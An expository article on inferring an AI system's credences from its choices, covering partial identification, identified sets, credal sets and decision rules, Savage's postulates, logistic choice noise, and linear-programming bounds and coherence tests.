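# Partial identification of AI credences from finite choice data

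## Credences, choices and identified sets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe a credence directly, in a person or in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so observers try to infer it from behaviour. The behaviour usually narrows down the credence but doesn't determine its exact value. Partial identification, an approach developed in econometrics, therefore reports every value that fits the data and a stated list of assumptions, whereas older methods would report a single estimate.

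Suppose an observer wants to know how likely an AI system thinks it is that a shipment will arrive by Friday. The observer offers the system a menu, the finite set of options available on one occasion. One option is a ticket that pays one unit if the shipment arrives by Friday and nothing otherwise, and the other is a sure payment of 0.4 units. The system takes the ticket. Later the observer offers the same ticket against a sure payment of 0.6 units, and the system takes the sure payment.

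To get from these two choices to a credence, the observer needs the system's utility, a number for how much it values each outcome, and a rule that links credence and utility to choice. The standard rule says that the agent maximises expected utility. For each option it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its credence that the outcome will come about, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest sum. If the payoffs are themselves the utilities, and *p* is the system's credence that the shipment will arrive by Friday, the ticket has an expected utility of

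*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

while the sure payments are worth 0.4 and 0.6 whatever *p* may be. A system that takes the ticket over 0.4 must have *p* ≥ 0.4, and one that takes 0.6 over the ticket must have *p* ≤ 0.6. Its credence therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The endpoints stay in because an agent with a credence of exactly 0.4 would be indifferent on the first menu and might take either option. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) such tickets go by the name of indicator gambles, and they reveal credences in this simple way only if the agent values each further unit of payoff equally and does not care about risk.

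### What unlimited data would settle

The economist Charles Manski, who did most to build the approach, splits the problem of inference in two in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006). Statistical inference concerns how far sampling error limits what one can conclude from a sample of limited size, and identification concerns what one could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Many AI systems answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which creates sampling error. Repeated runs can remove that error, but they don't solve the identification problem. If the system always maximises expected utility, credences of 0.45 and 0.55 lead to the same choices on the two menus above, and a million further runs of those menus would not tell them apart. A new menu would, for instance one with the ticket against a sure 0.5. The data are finite here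 in the sense that they cover few menus.

The identified set is the set of values that would remain possible if there were no sampling error. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, defines it as the collection of values that could have generated the observed data under the maintained assumptions. In the example, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. These bounds are sharp, which *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) defines as meaning that no tighter pair would still cover the identified set. Bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 would be valid but not sharp, because they include 0.35, and an agent with that credence would have taken the sure 0.4. Molinari calls a larger set like this an outer region. Outer regions are often easier to calculate and sometimes good enough, but they lose some of the information in the data and assumptions.

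An identified set need not be an interval. Suppose the system chooses from three options: the ticket, an opposite ticket that pays one unit if the shipment does *not* arrive by Friday, and a sure 0.6. If the observer learns that the system took one of the tickets, but not which, then *p* is either at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. The lowest and highest possible credences are 0 and 1, so the sharp bounds are the same as if the observer had learned nothing, even though the observer has ruled out everything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes a related complaint about the habit of reporting only bounds: two data sets can yield the same bounds on an average effect even though one establishes a positive effect for some subgroup and the other establishes no effect for anyone. The sensible response is to report the whole set, or whatever else the assumptions support,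 next to the bounds.

The width of the identified set depends heavily on what the observer assumes. With no assumption linking credence to choice, the two choices about the shipment are consistent with every credence from 0 to 1. If the observer assumes that the system maximises expected utility and prefers larger payoffs to smaller ones, but nothing more about its utility, the choices exclude only 0 and 1. Adding the assumption that payoffs are utilities narrows the set to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. If the observer also assumes that the system thinks arrival and non-arrival equally likely, the credence is exactly 0.5, but this follows from that assumption alone, not from the choices.

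Stronger assumptions tighten the bounds but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Suppose the system's utility is really the square root of the payoff, so that a sure 0.4 has a utility of about 0.63 and a sure 0.6 about 0.77. The same two choices then imply a credence between 0.63 and 0.77. An observer who treated payoffs as utilities would report an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which does not overlap with the correct one. This can happen even when the bounds are sharp, because bounds are sharp only relative to the assumptions.

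Manski recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions from weakest to strongest and reporting how each one changes what can be concluded. His practical argument is that researchers who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on what follows from weak ones. He also thinks that scientific and public life reward definite findings, which tempts people to assume more than they can defend. Molinari quotes a similar warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl from 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

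Economists had published scattered bounds of this kind since at least the 1930s, but the systematic programme dates from around 1990, with work such as Manski (1989), *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. Missing data provide the simplest example. Suppose 80 of 100 people reply to a survey, and 40 of them report an income above some line. If nothing is known about the other 20, the share of all 100 above the line is between 40 and 60 per cent, and the width of that range equals the share who did not reply. Treatment effects pose a worse version of this problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one treatment would have fared under another. Manski found that without further assumptions the data are always compatible with every treatment having the same distribution of outcomes, so they cannot show which treatment is better. An observer of an AI system faces much the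 same problem, because the choices it would have made from menus it never faced are also unobserved.

### Why choices rather than statements

It would be simpler to ask the system for a probability. Manski, the founder of partial identification, favours doing this with people, as a supplement to observing their choices. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017), he points out that one choice by an expected-utility maximiser may fit many plausible combinations of utility and probability, and he recommends surveys that ask for numerical probabilities. He recalls that economists were traditionally taught to go by what people do and not by what they say, and he thinks this was a mistake. Although his argument is about human beings, anyone who wants to infer an AI system's credences from its choices has to address it.

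Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a probability stated by a language model may be text with no connection to any decision the model makes, and that fine-tuning could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Experimenters can encourage people to answer honestly by paying for accuracy, on the assumption that people like money. Assuming any specific utility is much harder to justify for a language model. This is also a problem for inference from choices, since the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 rested on an assumption about utility. On medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability in one context window (the text a model works from) and for a decision in another. The decisions carried information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities lacked, though the gap was small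 for the strongest models.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) report more favourable results for stated probabilities. For each case, they inferred one hidden number, a degree of belief, from a model's responses to sixteen prompts, some asking for probabilities and most for decisions. With the best models, the response to a single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. With weak models it did considerably worse. So a strong model's stated probability is decent evidence of its credence, but showing this required a comparison with decisions, and a new model would need the same check. That is a good reason to treat choices as the basic data and validate statements against them.

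On this approach, a language model's credence is the one that best represents its choices. This claim is only about behaviour, so it does not imply that there is a number somewhere inside the model or that the model experiences anything like confidence or doubt. Smolin and Wilder take a similar view, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictive results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also discuss interpretationism, a bolder view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An observer can compute bounds on a credence without deciding whether interpretationism is true.

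### Two reasons for a range

A result such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" can mean two quite different things. Perhaps the system has one exact credence and the observer does not know which. Or perhaps the system has no exact credence, and the most faithful description of its belief state is itself a set of probability functions, which philosophers and statisticians call a credal set. (A probability function assigns a credence to every proposition in question at once, in keeping with the laws of probability.)

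The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that people constantly confused an observer's ignorance of an agent's credence with the agent's own lack of an exact credence. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, uses the image of a black box to explain the difference. In the case of ignorance, the box holds a single probability function, and the set lists rival hypotheses about which function it is. On the alternative Levi favoured, the box may hold several functions, and the agent is permitted to use any of them to calculate expected utilities. Levi reserved "imprecise" for the observer's ignorance and called the agent's lack of an exact credence "indeterminate", but later writers often use "imprecise" for both. In what follows, a precise agent has a single probability function and maximises expected utility, and an imprecise agent has a credal set.

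An imprecise agent needs a different decision rule, because an option may have the highest expected utility under one probability function in its credal set but not under another. De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) studies two generalisations of expected utility maximisation. E-admissibility permits an option if it maximises expected utility under at least one function in the set. Maximality permits an option unless a single rival has higher expected utility under every function in the set. The two rules permit the same options for a precise agent.

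E-admissibility, maximality and the maxmin rule can disagree about which options an agent may choose. Suppose an agent's credal set for the shipment's arrival runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and it can choose a ticket that pays 1 if the shipment arrives, a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a sure 0.45. E-admissibility excludes the sure payment, because at least one ticket is worth 0.5 or more under every probability function in the set. Maximality permits it, because each ticket is worth only 0.4 at one end of the range, so neither beats the sure payment under every function. The maxmin rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest, which is also the sure payment, since its worst case is 0.45 and each ticket's is 0.4. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, works through a coin-tossing example in which E-admissibility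 likewise excludes a constant payment that the other two rules permit.

Whether an agent has an unknown precise credence or a credal set can affect its choices, as Levi shows with a well-known problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent can bet on red or on black on one menu, and on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow" on another. Every winning bet pays 100 dollars. Many people prefer red on the first menu and "black or yellow" on the second. An agent with precise credences cannot strictly prefer both, because the first preference requires a higher credence in red than in black and the second requires the reverse. This is true whatever the curvature of its utility for money, because every bet has the same two possible prizes. If the agent instead has a credal set in which red always has probability 1/3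 and black has anything from 0 to 2/3, all four bets are E-admissible on their menus, and the agent may consistently take red on the first and "black or yellow" on the second.

Credal sets seem to be common among people. In *Precise or imprecise probabilities*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) asked older Americans about their chances of developing late-onset dementia and of needing long-term care. They distinguished imprecise probabilities from exact ones that respondents had rounded, and found that nearly half of the respondents held imprecise ones.

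Both reasons for a range can apply at once, since an observer may be unsure which credal set an agent has. The identified set then contains credal sets, whereas for a precise agent it contains single probability functions. If the system in the shipment example follows E-admissibility, taking the ticket over 0.4 requires only that *some* function in its credal set give the event a probability of at least 0.4, and taking the sure 0.6 requires only that some function give the event a probability of at most 0.6. A credal set from 0.1 to 0.9 is therefore consistent with both choices.

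### Picks, rejections and retained options

That weakening arises because a system can pass over an option that its decision rule permits. A pick is the one option the system takes from a menu. A rejection is information that the system's decision rule excludes an option. A retained option is one the rule permits, whether or not the system picked it.

Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, distinguish formally between not picking an option and rejecting it. They describe an agent by a choice function, which assigns to each menu a subset of its options. When the subset has several members, they interpret this as the agent rejecting every other option but having too little information to decide among those that remain, not as the agent choosing all of them. If the agent must act, it will pick one of the remaining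 options without having rejected the others.

This makes little difference for a precise agent. Manski notes that an observed choice reveals only that the agent weakly prefers the chosen action to the others available, meaning that it likes it at least as well, and not how the agent ranks the others among themselves. So if a precise system picks the ticket over a sure 0.4, its credence is at least 0.4. If the observer somehow learns that the system also rejects the sure payment, its credence is above 0.4, which removes only the point 0.4 from the identified set.

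An imprecise agent can pick one option without rejecting the other. Suppose the system follows E-admissibility and its credal set gives the event probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. It retains both the ticket and the sure payment of 0.4, and happens to pick the ticket. An observer who reads the pick correctly concludes that the highest probability in the set is at least 0.4, which is true. An observer who mistakes it for a rejection of the sure payment concludes that every probability in the set is above 0.4, which rules out the system's actual credal set.

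## The case for recovering a single credence

The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 in the shipment example came from only two menus and depended on treating payoffs as utilities. Anyone who wants a single credence can object that well-chosen menus let an observer compare probabilities without knowing what the prizes are worth to the system, and that enough menus make the interval too narrow to matter. This argument is about agents with precise credences, and its main ideas are about a century old.

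### Tickets that carry the same prize

Suppose the observer offers the system two tickets. One pays a prize if the shipment arrives by Friday, the other pays the same prize if it rains on Friday, and a losing ticket pays nothing. If *p* is the system's credence in arrival and *r* its credence in rain, the expected utility of the shipment ticket exceeds that of the rain ticket by

(*p* − *r*) × (utility of the prize − utility of nothing)

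As long as the system would rather have the prize than nothing, the second factor is positive, so only *p* − *r* decides which ticket is better. A system that prefers the shipment ticket therefore thinks arrival more probable than rain, whatever the prize is worth to it. (A pick shows only that *p* is at least *r*.)

This ranks events but doesn't give a number. To get one, the observer can replace the rain ticket with a ticket on a lottery wheel that has 100 equal sectors. If the system picks the shipment ticket over one that wins the same prize on 40 sectors, its credence is at least 0.4. If it picks a 60-sector ticket over the shipment ticket, its credence is at most 0.6. These are the same bounds as before, but they hold even if the system's utility is the square root of the payoff, the case where the observer inferred the wrong interval in the earlier example. The system doesn't have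 to maximise expected utility, as long as it always prefers a higher chance of the same prize and believes the wheel's stated odds.

The observer can now try 50 sectors, then 45 or 55, and so on, halving the interval each time. Starting from no information, ten comparisons on a wheel with 1,024 sectors leave an interval about 0.001 wide. The intervals narrow toward the matching probability, the chance of winning on the wheel at which the system would be indifferent between the two tickets. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use this point of indifference to find an agent's probability for an event, assuming that the point stays the same when the prizes change. The prize must also be worth the same to the system whether or not the shipment arrives, a condition that *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) calls a foundational caveat to the method.

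In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure credences without a wheel of known chances. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the procedure. It begins with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if the proposition is true, snow if it is false" and the same gamble with sun and snow swapped. An agent that goes by expected utility can be indifferent here only if its credence in the proposition is exactly 1/2.

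The observer can then use the proposition as a fair coin to measure utility. Give a payment of nothing a utility of 0 and a payment of one unit a utility of 1. Whatever sure payment the system values as much as a coin toss between these two must have a utility of 0.5. For a system with square-root utility, that payment is 0.25 units. A toss between 0.25 units and a full unit then has a utility of 0.75, and the system values it as much as a sure 0.5625 units. With enough such steps the observer has a complete utility scale, and can look for the sure payment *Z* that the system values as much as a gamble with outcome *X* if the shipment arrives and *Y* if it doesn't. The credence follows:

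*p* = (utility of *Z* − utility of *Y*) / (utility of *X* − utility of *Y*)

If the system values the original shipment ticket as much as a sure 0.5625 units, its credence is 0.75. An observer who treated payments as utilities would report a credence of 0.5625.

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which looks like a serious weakness. Ramsey himself thought this theory could not fit all the facts and called it a useful approximation. Bradley replies that measuring anything requires a theory of it, and that Ramsey was trying to measure belief given a theory of choice, not to justify that theory. This seems right, but it means that the measured credence is only as trustworthy as the theory is for the agent in question.

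### What makes the probability unique

The statistician Leonard Savage put these ideas into a system of postulates about preference, and the standard treatment is his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker 2020) restates the postulates for options with finitely many possible outcomes. Under these postulates, the agent can rank every pair of options, and its rankings are transitive (P1). If two options have the same outcome when some event occurs, their ranking doesn't depend on what that outcome is (P2). If the agent doesn't dismiss an event as impossible, improving an option's outcome on that event improves the option (P3). The agent's preferences between same-prize tickets don't change when the observer substitutes a different prize (P4). The agent prefers some outcomes to others (P5).

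P4 lets the observer infer from a preference between tickets which event the AI considers more probable. Together, P1 to P5 yield a ranking of events by probability, but a ranking may fit many probability functions or none. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) mentions a ranking with only five states of the world that no probability function fits.

Savage obtained a unique credence by adding a sixth postulate, P6. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, P6 requires that the observer can divide all the possibilities into finitely many events, each so improbable that substituting a given outcome on any one of them, however good or bad, would not overturn the preference. Suppose the only events are the shipment's arrival and non-arrival. The only informative same-prize comparison is then between a ticket on arrival and a ticket on non-arrival.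 If the system prefers the ticket on arrival, its credence in arrival is above 1/2, but it could be 0.51 or 0.99. If the observer can also divide the possibilities into *n* equally probable pieces, the credence must lie between some *k*/*n* and (*k* + 1)/*n*, as with the wheel. These intervals shrink to a point only if *n* can be made arbitrarily large, and P6 guarantees ever finer, nearly equal divisions.

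No finite collection of events can satisfy P6, because one of the events the agent thinks possible must be the least probable. P6 would require dividing all the possibilities into events less probable than that one. The agent would have to regard every one of these as impossible, even though one of them must happen. Savage's full set of assumptions needed as many events as there are points on a line. Gaifman and Liu proved that a countable infinity, as many as there are whole numbers, can be enough. With finitely many events, they write, preferences constrain the probabilities but generally don't determine them.

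There are exceptions. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with weaker conditions that also cover finitely many equally probable states. If an agent is indifferent between same-prize tickets on any two faces of a die, for example, its credence in each face must be 1/6. Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, likewise derive a unique probability from events that the agent treats as interchangeable, without assuming monotonicity or continuity. But these results depend on exact indifference, which a pick can't reveal, because an agent that thinks one face very slightly more probable than another could make the same picks. So a finite set of picks leaves an interval even on the most favourable assumptions about the agent. A defender of single credences can fairly say that an interval 0.001 wide works as a single credence for nearly every purpose.

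### Beliefs from investment decisions

Wheels and same-prize tickets are artificial, and an observer might see only ordinary economic decisions. Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017) prove in *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand* that such decisions can be enough to identify beliefs. They consider an investor who decides how much to consume today and how much of each asset to buy. The observer knows how the investor's demand responds to prices and initial wealth, but not the investor's utility function or beliefs about future income and asset payoffs.

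The reasoning is easiest to follow with one asset. An investor who maximises expected utility buys until the expected benefit of a little more of the asset equals its cost in consumption today:

*β* × Σ *π*ₛ *r*ₛ *u*′(*e*ₛ + *r*ₛ*y*) = *q* × *u*′(*x*₀)

On the right, *q* is the price of the asset, *x*₀ is consumption today, and *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. On the left, *β* is the weight the investor gives to the future and *y* is the amount of the asset it holds. The sum runs over future states *s*. The investor has credence *π*ₛ in state *s*, where it expects other income *e*ₛ and a payoff *r*ₛ per unit of the asset.

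If the investor holds the same amount of the asset but consumes different amounts today, the left side of the equation doesn't change. The right side can't change either, so the price must move in inverse proportion to the marginal utility of today's consumption. The observer knows the prices and so learns the shape of the utility function. As the holding *y* varies, the left side traces a known curve made up of one term for each future state. If no combination of terms from other possible states produces the same curve, only one set of credences, incomes and payoffs fits it.

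In a working-paper version, Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015) show that demand identifies beliefs if and only if the utilities in different possible states, together with a constant, are linearly independent as functions of the holdings. The result applies to utility functions that are analytic (so that their behaviour on any small interval determines them everywhere) and have no vanishing derivatives. A simple way to ensure linear independence is to include a risk-free asset and assume that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

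The conditions matter because some standard utility functions make it impossible to recover an investor's beliefs fully from its choices. An investor with logarithmic utility and no future income, whose only available asset is risky, always spends a fraction *β*/(1 + *β*) of its wealth on that asset, whatever it believes about the payoffs. Adding a risk-free asset would solve this problem. With quadratic utility, demand depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the payoffs, so the observer can't learn anything else about the investor's beliefs.

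The theorem also requires far more data than a list of picks. The observer must know the investor's demand at every combination of prices and wealth in some range, though that range can be arbitrarily small. With finitely many observations, beliefs "obviously cannot be identified", as Kübler and Polemarchakis write in the published supplement. They prove, however, that under their conditions, beliefs constructed to fit the data converge to the true ones as the observations fill in the range.

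*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves a similar convergence result for choices from pairs of options. But more data of this kind don't automatically help. An early version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2017), gives the example of a subject who always prefers larger numbers and chooses between pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous preference that ranks 0 above 1 still fits all of them. The observer has to rule out such preferences in advance, for instance by assuming that more is always better, which is a mild assumption for tickets and payments.

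### Choice shares and logistic noise

So far, this report has assumed that the agent never makes a mistake. The statistical case for a single credence drops that assumption and uses a language model's inconsistency between runs as evidence. If the model chooses the ticket over a sure payment in 73 per cent of runs, that share indicates which option the model values more and, given a suitable assumption about noise, by how much.

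The usual assumption is logistic. If payoffs are utilities and the sure payment is *c*, the share of runs in which the system takes the ticket is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*λ*(*p* − *c*)))

where *λ* is a noise parameter. When *λ* is 0 the system picks at random, and when *λ* is very large it almost always picks the better option. Taking logarithms of the odds gives a more convenient form:

*λ*(*p* − *c*) = ln(share / (1 − share))

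Suppose the system takes the shipment ticket 73 per cent of the time against a sure 0.4 and 27 per cent of the time against a sure 0.6. The right side is very close to 1 for the first menu and to −1 for the second, so *λ*(*p* − 0.4) = 1 and *λ*(*p* − 0.6) = −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.2*λ* = 2, so the noise parameter *λ* is 10 and the credence *p* is 0.5.

The observer needs both menus, because the 73 per cent alone shows only that *p* = 0.4 + 1/*λ*. A noise parameter *λ* of 10 gives a credence of 0.5, while a *λ* of 5 gives 0.6, because a system with a lower *λ* is noisier and needs a larger advantage to take the ticket equally often.

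The method suits language models unusually well. People who face the same menu a hundred times remember their earlier answers, get bored, or try to be consistent. A model that starts each run in a fresh context has no record of the other runs, so the observer can treat them as independent draws. Chambers and colleagues avoid repeated menus in their statistical model so that they don't have to decide whether a subject's answers to the same menu would be independent. Models are also easy to run many times, and with 1,000 runs of each menu in the example, the standard error of the estimated credence is about 0.005.

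The logistic curve has some basis in how language models work. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a model gives every candidate a score and normally draws one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If one of two tokens announces the choice, the share is exactly a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The observer still has to assume that this difference is proportional to *p* − *c*, which the mechanism doesn't guarantee. The mechanism also gives weaker support for the curve if the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. If the experimenter turns the randomness off, the shares go to 0 or 100 per cent, and the observer can again recover only an interval.

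A critic will say that the exact number comes from the curve rather than the data, which is partly right. If the observer assumes only that the system takes the better option more than half the time, as Chambers and colleagues do, the two shares are compatible with every credence strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. A defender can reply that predicting how often the system will take the ticket on a new menu requires some assumption about the form of the noise, and that the observer can test this assumption on choices held out from the estimation. With a credence of 0.5 and a noise parameter of 10, the system should take the ticket 88 per cent of the time against a sure 0.3. If it instead chose the better option at the same rate however large the advantage, it would take the ticket 73 per cent of the time. A few hundred runs would be enough to distinguish these two cases. Normally distributed noise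 would be much harder to distinguish from logistic noise, since it predicts 89 per cent, but here it also gives a credence of 0.5.

Held-out choices are a weaker test when they resemble the choices the observer used for the estimate. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.4 and a general bias towards tickets, which adds 1 to the log odds of choosing a ticket over any sure payment. Since 10(0.4 − *c*) + 1 equals 10(0.5 − *c*) for every *c*, it behaves like an unbiased system with a credence of 0.5, however many sure payments the observer tries. To detect the bias, the observer needs a different kind of menu. If the ticket instead pays when the shipment does *not* arrive, the unbiased system would be evenly split at a sure payment of 0.5 and the biased one at 0.7. Replacing the sure payment with a wheel ticket for the same prize would also work, because the bias would favour both options equally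 and cancel out.

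## The case for reporting bounds when payoffs are known

In the shipment example, the estimate of 0.5 depended on the logistic curve as well as on the choice shares. An observer who doesn't trust the curve can leave it out and report every credence consistent with the choices. This approach still treats payoffs as utilities. It is easiest to explain for a precise agent that never makes mistakes, and noise can be added later.

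The choices on the two shipment menus fit credences of 0.45 and 0.55 equally well, so they can't change how plausible one is compared with the other. A Bayesian might object that the observer should report an average that gives more weight to the more plausible values in the interval, but that average depends on opinions the observer held before seeing any choices.

An observer often needs only a range. If a manager would order a replacement only when the system's credence that the original will arrive is below 0.3, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to decide against ordering. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same interval would leave the decision open, and reporting just the midpoint would hide that.

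### Choices as linear inequalities

Divide the possibilities into three: the shipment arrives by Friday (A), arrives at the weekend (B), or arrives later or never (C). The system's credences *a*, *b* and *c* can't be negative and must add up to 1. The observer sees three choices:

- The system takes a ticket on A over a sure 0.3, so *a* ≥ 0.3.
- It takes a sure 0.6 over a ticket on "A or B", so *a* + *b* ≤ 0.6.
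- It takes a ticket on C over a ticket on A, so *c* ≥ *a*.

All three inequalities have the same form. If the system picks option *f* from a menu that also contains option *g*, then

Σ *p*(*s*) × [*u*(*f*, *s*) − *u*(*g*, *s*)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, *p*(*s*) is the credence in each state, and *u*(*f*, *s*) is the utility of option *f* in that state. The observer knows the utilities, so the only unknowns are the credences, each multiplied by a known number. That makes the inequality linear. A pick from a menu of five options yields four such inequalities, one for each option the system passed over.

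The possible combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* form a triangle, and each linear inequality cuts a piece off it along a straight line. The three choices leave a four-sided figure with corners (*a*, *b*, *c*) at (0.3, 0, 0.7), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With more states the figure has more dimensions, and its general name is a polytope.

To bound the credence in an event, the observer searches the polytope for its lowest and highest values. Each search is a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The lowest and highest values each occur at some corner, so here the observer can read the bounds from the list of corners. They are 0.3 to 0.5 for A, 0 to 0.3 for B, and 0.4 to 0.7 for C. Without the choice between the tickets on C and A, the credence in A could be as high as 0.6.

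*Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors* (Komarova, 2009) describes how to find such bounds by eliminating one unknown at a time, which is easy to do by hand here. Since *c* equals 1 − *a* − *b*, the condition *c* ≥ *a* becomes *b* ≤ 1 − 2*a*. The choice of the sure 0.6 means that *b* ≤ 0.6 − *a*. Because *b* is at least 0, both of these upper limits must be at least 0 too, so *a* ≤ 0.5 and *a* ≤ 0.6. Together with *a* ≥ 0.3, this gives the interval from 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of the sure 0.6 has no effect on the upper bound for A, because the limit of 0.5 is stricter.

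The idea is older than partial identification. The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked what a set of probability judgements implies about the probability of another event, and Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, turned his answer into a linear program that accepts bounds and orderings as inputs. Choices supply both, such as the bound *a* ≥ 0.3 and the ordering *c* ≥ *a*. Lad and colleagues also extended the method to conditional probabilities. For example, if the system learned that the shipment would arrive before Monday, its credence in a Friday arrival would be *a* / (*a* + *b*), which is between 0.5 and 1 in the polytope.

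Reporting only the three intervals would lose information. The credences *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4 lie inside them and add up to 1, but violate *c* ≥ *a*. An observer who needs to compare A with C should therefore keep the inequalities and solve a new linear program for *c* − *a*. The lowest value of *c* − *a* is then 0, whereas the intervals alone would allow −0.1.

Prompts for language models can yield the same kind of inequality without mentioning tickets. In a prompt from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a model can handle a case for a flat fee or on contingency, in which case it receives a reward only if a stated event happens. If the fee is 300 and the reward is 1,000, choosing contingency implies a credence of at least 0.3. In another prompt, a bookmaker offers a bet. If a model with credence *p* stakes 40 units for a net gain of 60, then 60*p*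 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), so *p* is at least 0.4. In these prompts, the model must also state a probability in the same reply, just before the decision, so it may fit its decision to that number. To get independent evidence from choices, an observer should ask for the decision alone.

The linear program becomes hard to solve when there are many propositions, because it has one unknown for each possible state. Twenty logically independent yes-or-no questions produce about a million states. The observer can often reduce the number of unknowns by grouping states that no menu distinguishes.

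### How quickly the bounds tighten

The halving method described for the lottery wheel works equally well with sure payments. After *n* picks, the interval for the credence has width 2^(−*n*), or about 0.001 for ten picks. With two options on each menu, no method can guarantee a narrower interval from ten picks, because there are at most 1,024 possible patterns of picks.

Data that the observer didn't design are usually much less informative. Suppose the sure payments are random numbers between 0 and 1. The interval then runs from the highest payment below the system's credence to the lowest payment above it, and its expected width is

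[2 − *p*^(*n* + 1) − (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1)] / (*n* + 1)

or about 2/(*n* + 1) unless *p* is very close to 0 or 1. Ten random payments leave an expected width of about 0.18. They cut the range from 0 to 1 into eleven pieces with an average length of 1/11, but the credence is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one, which roughly doubles the expected width. To get down to 0.001 the observer would need about 2,000 random payments. Evenly spaced payments do better, with a width of 1/(*n* + 1), or 0.09 for ten of them.

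A longer menu can extract more from a single pick. Consider these four options, with payoffs that depend on whether the shipment arrives by Friday:

| Option | Payoff if it arrives | Payoff if it doesn't | Best for credences from |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| X | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Y | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 0.75 to 1 |

One pick narrows the credence to a quarter of the range, whereas repeated halving would take two rounds to do the same. The observer could make the intervals as small as desired by adding options. But neighbouring options would then be almost equally good, so a system would lose very little by choosing carelessly.

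A more serious weakness of halving is that it cannot detect a mistaken pick. Suppose the system's credence is 0.45, but on the first menu it mistakenly takes the ticket over a sure 0.5. The observer then searches only between 0.5 and 1. If the system makes no further mistakes, it takes every later sure payment, and after ten picks the observer reports a credence between 0.5 and 0.501. This interval fits every pick but excludes the true credence. Since each new payment lies inside the remaining interval, no later pick can contradict an earlier one. To catch such mistakes, a careful observer should include some menus whose results already seem settled.

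### When no credence fits

Other designs can produce contradictions. Suppose that, after the three choices about A, B and C, the system takes a ticket on B over a sure 0.35. That choice implies *b* ≥ 0.35, but *a* ≥ 0.3 and *a* + *b* ≤ 0.6 together imply *b* ≤ 0.3. The identified set is empty, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

The contradictory choices also lose money. The system gives up 0.65 units by taking the tickets on A and B. It gains 0.6 units by refusing the ticket on "A or B", but forgoes a payout equal to that of the other two tickets combined. Whatever happens to the shipment, it ends up 0.05 units worse off than if it had made the opposite choice each time. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that whenever no probability function satisfies all the inequalities, some combination of the choices, each suitably scaled up or down, loses for certain.

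De Finetti proved a similar theorem for stated probabilities, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using it to test language models. A linear program searches for the set of bets that would extract the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. The profit is zero if and only if the model's probabilities are coherent. The test doesn't require knowing what actually happened, and a model that passes can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews stresses that passing shows only that some probability function fits the answers, and that this function could still be very inaccurate.

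How informative a pass is depends on the menus. On the two original shipment menus, the only contradictory response pattern of the four is choosing the ticket over a sure 0.6 but a sure 0.4 over the ticket, so a system that chose by tossing a coin would pass three times out of four. With ten evenly spaced payments, only 11 of the 1,024 patterns fit any credence, and the same system would pass about 1 per cent of the time, whereas with halving it would always pass.

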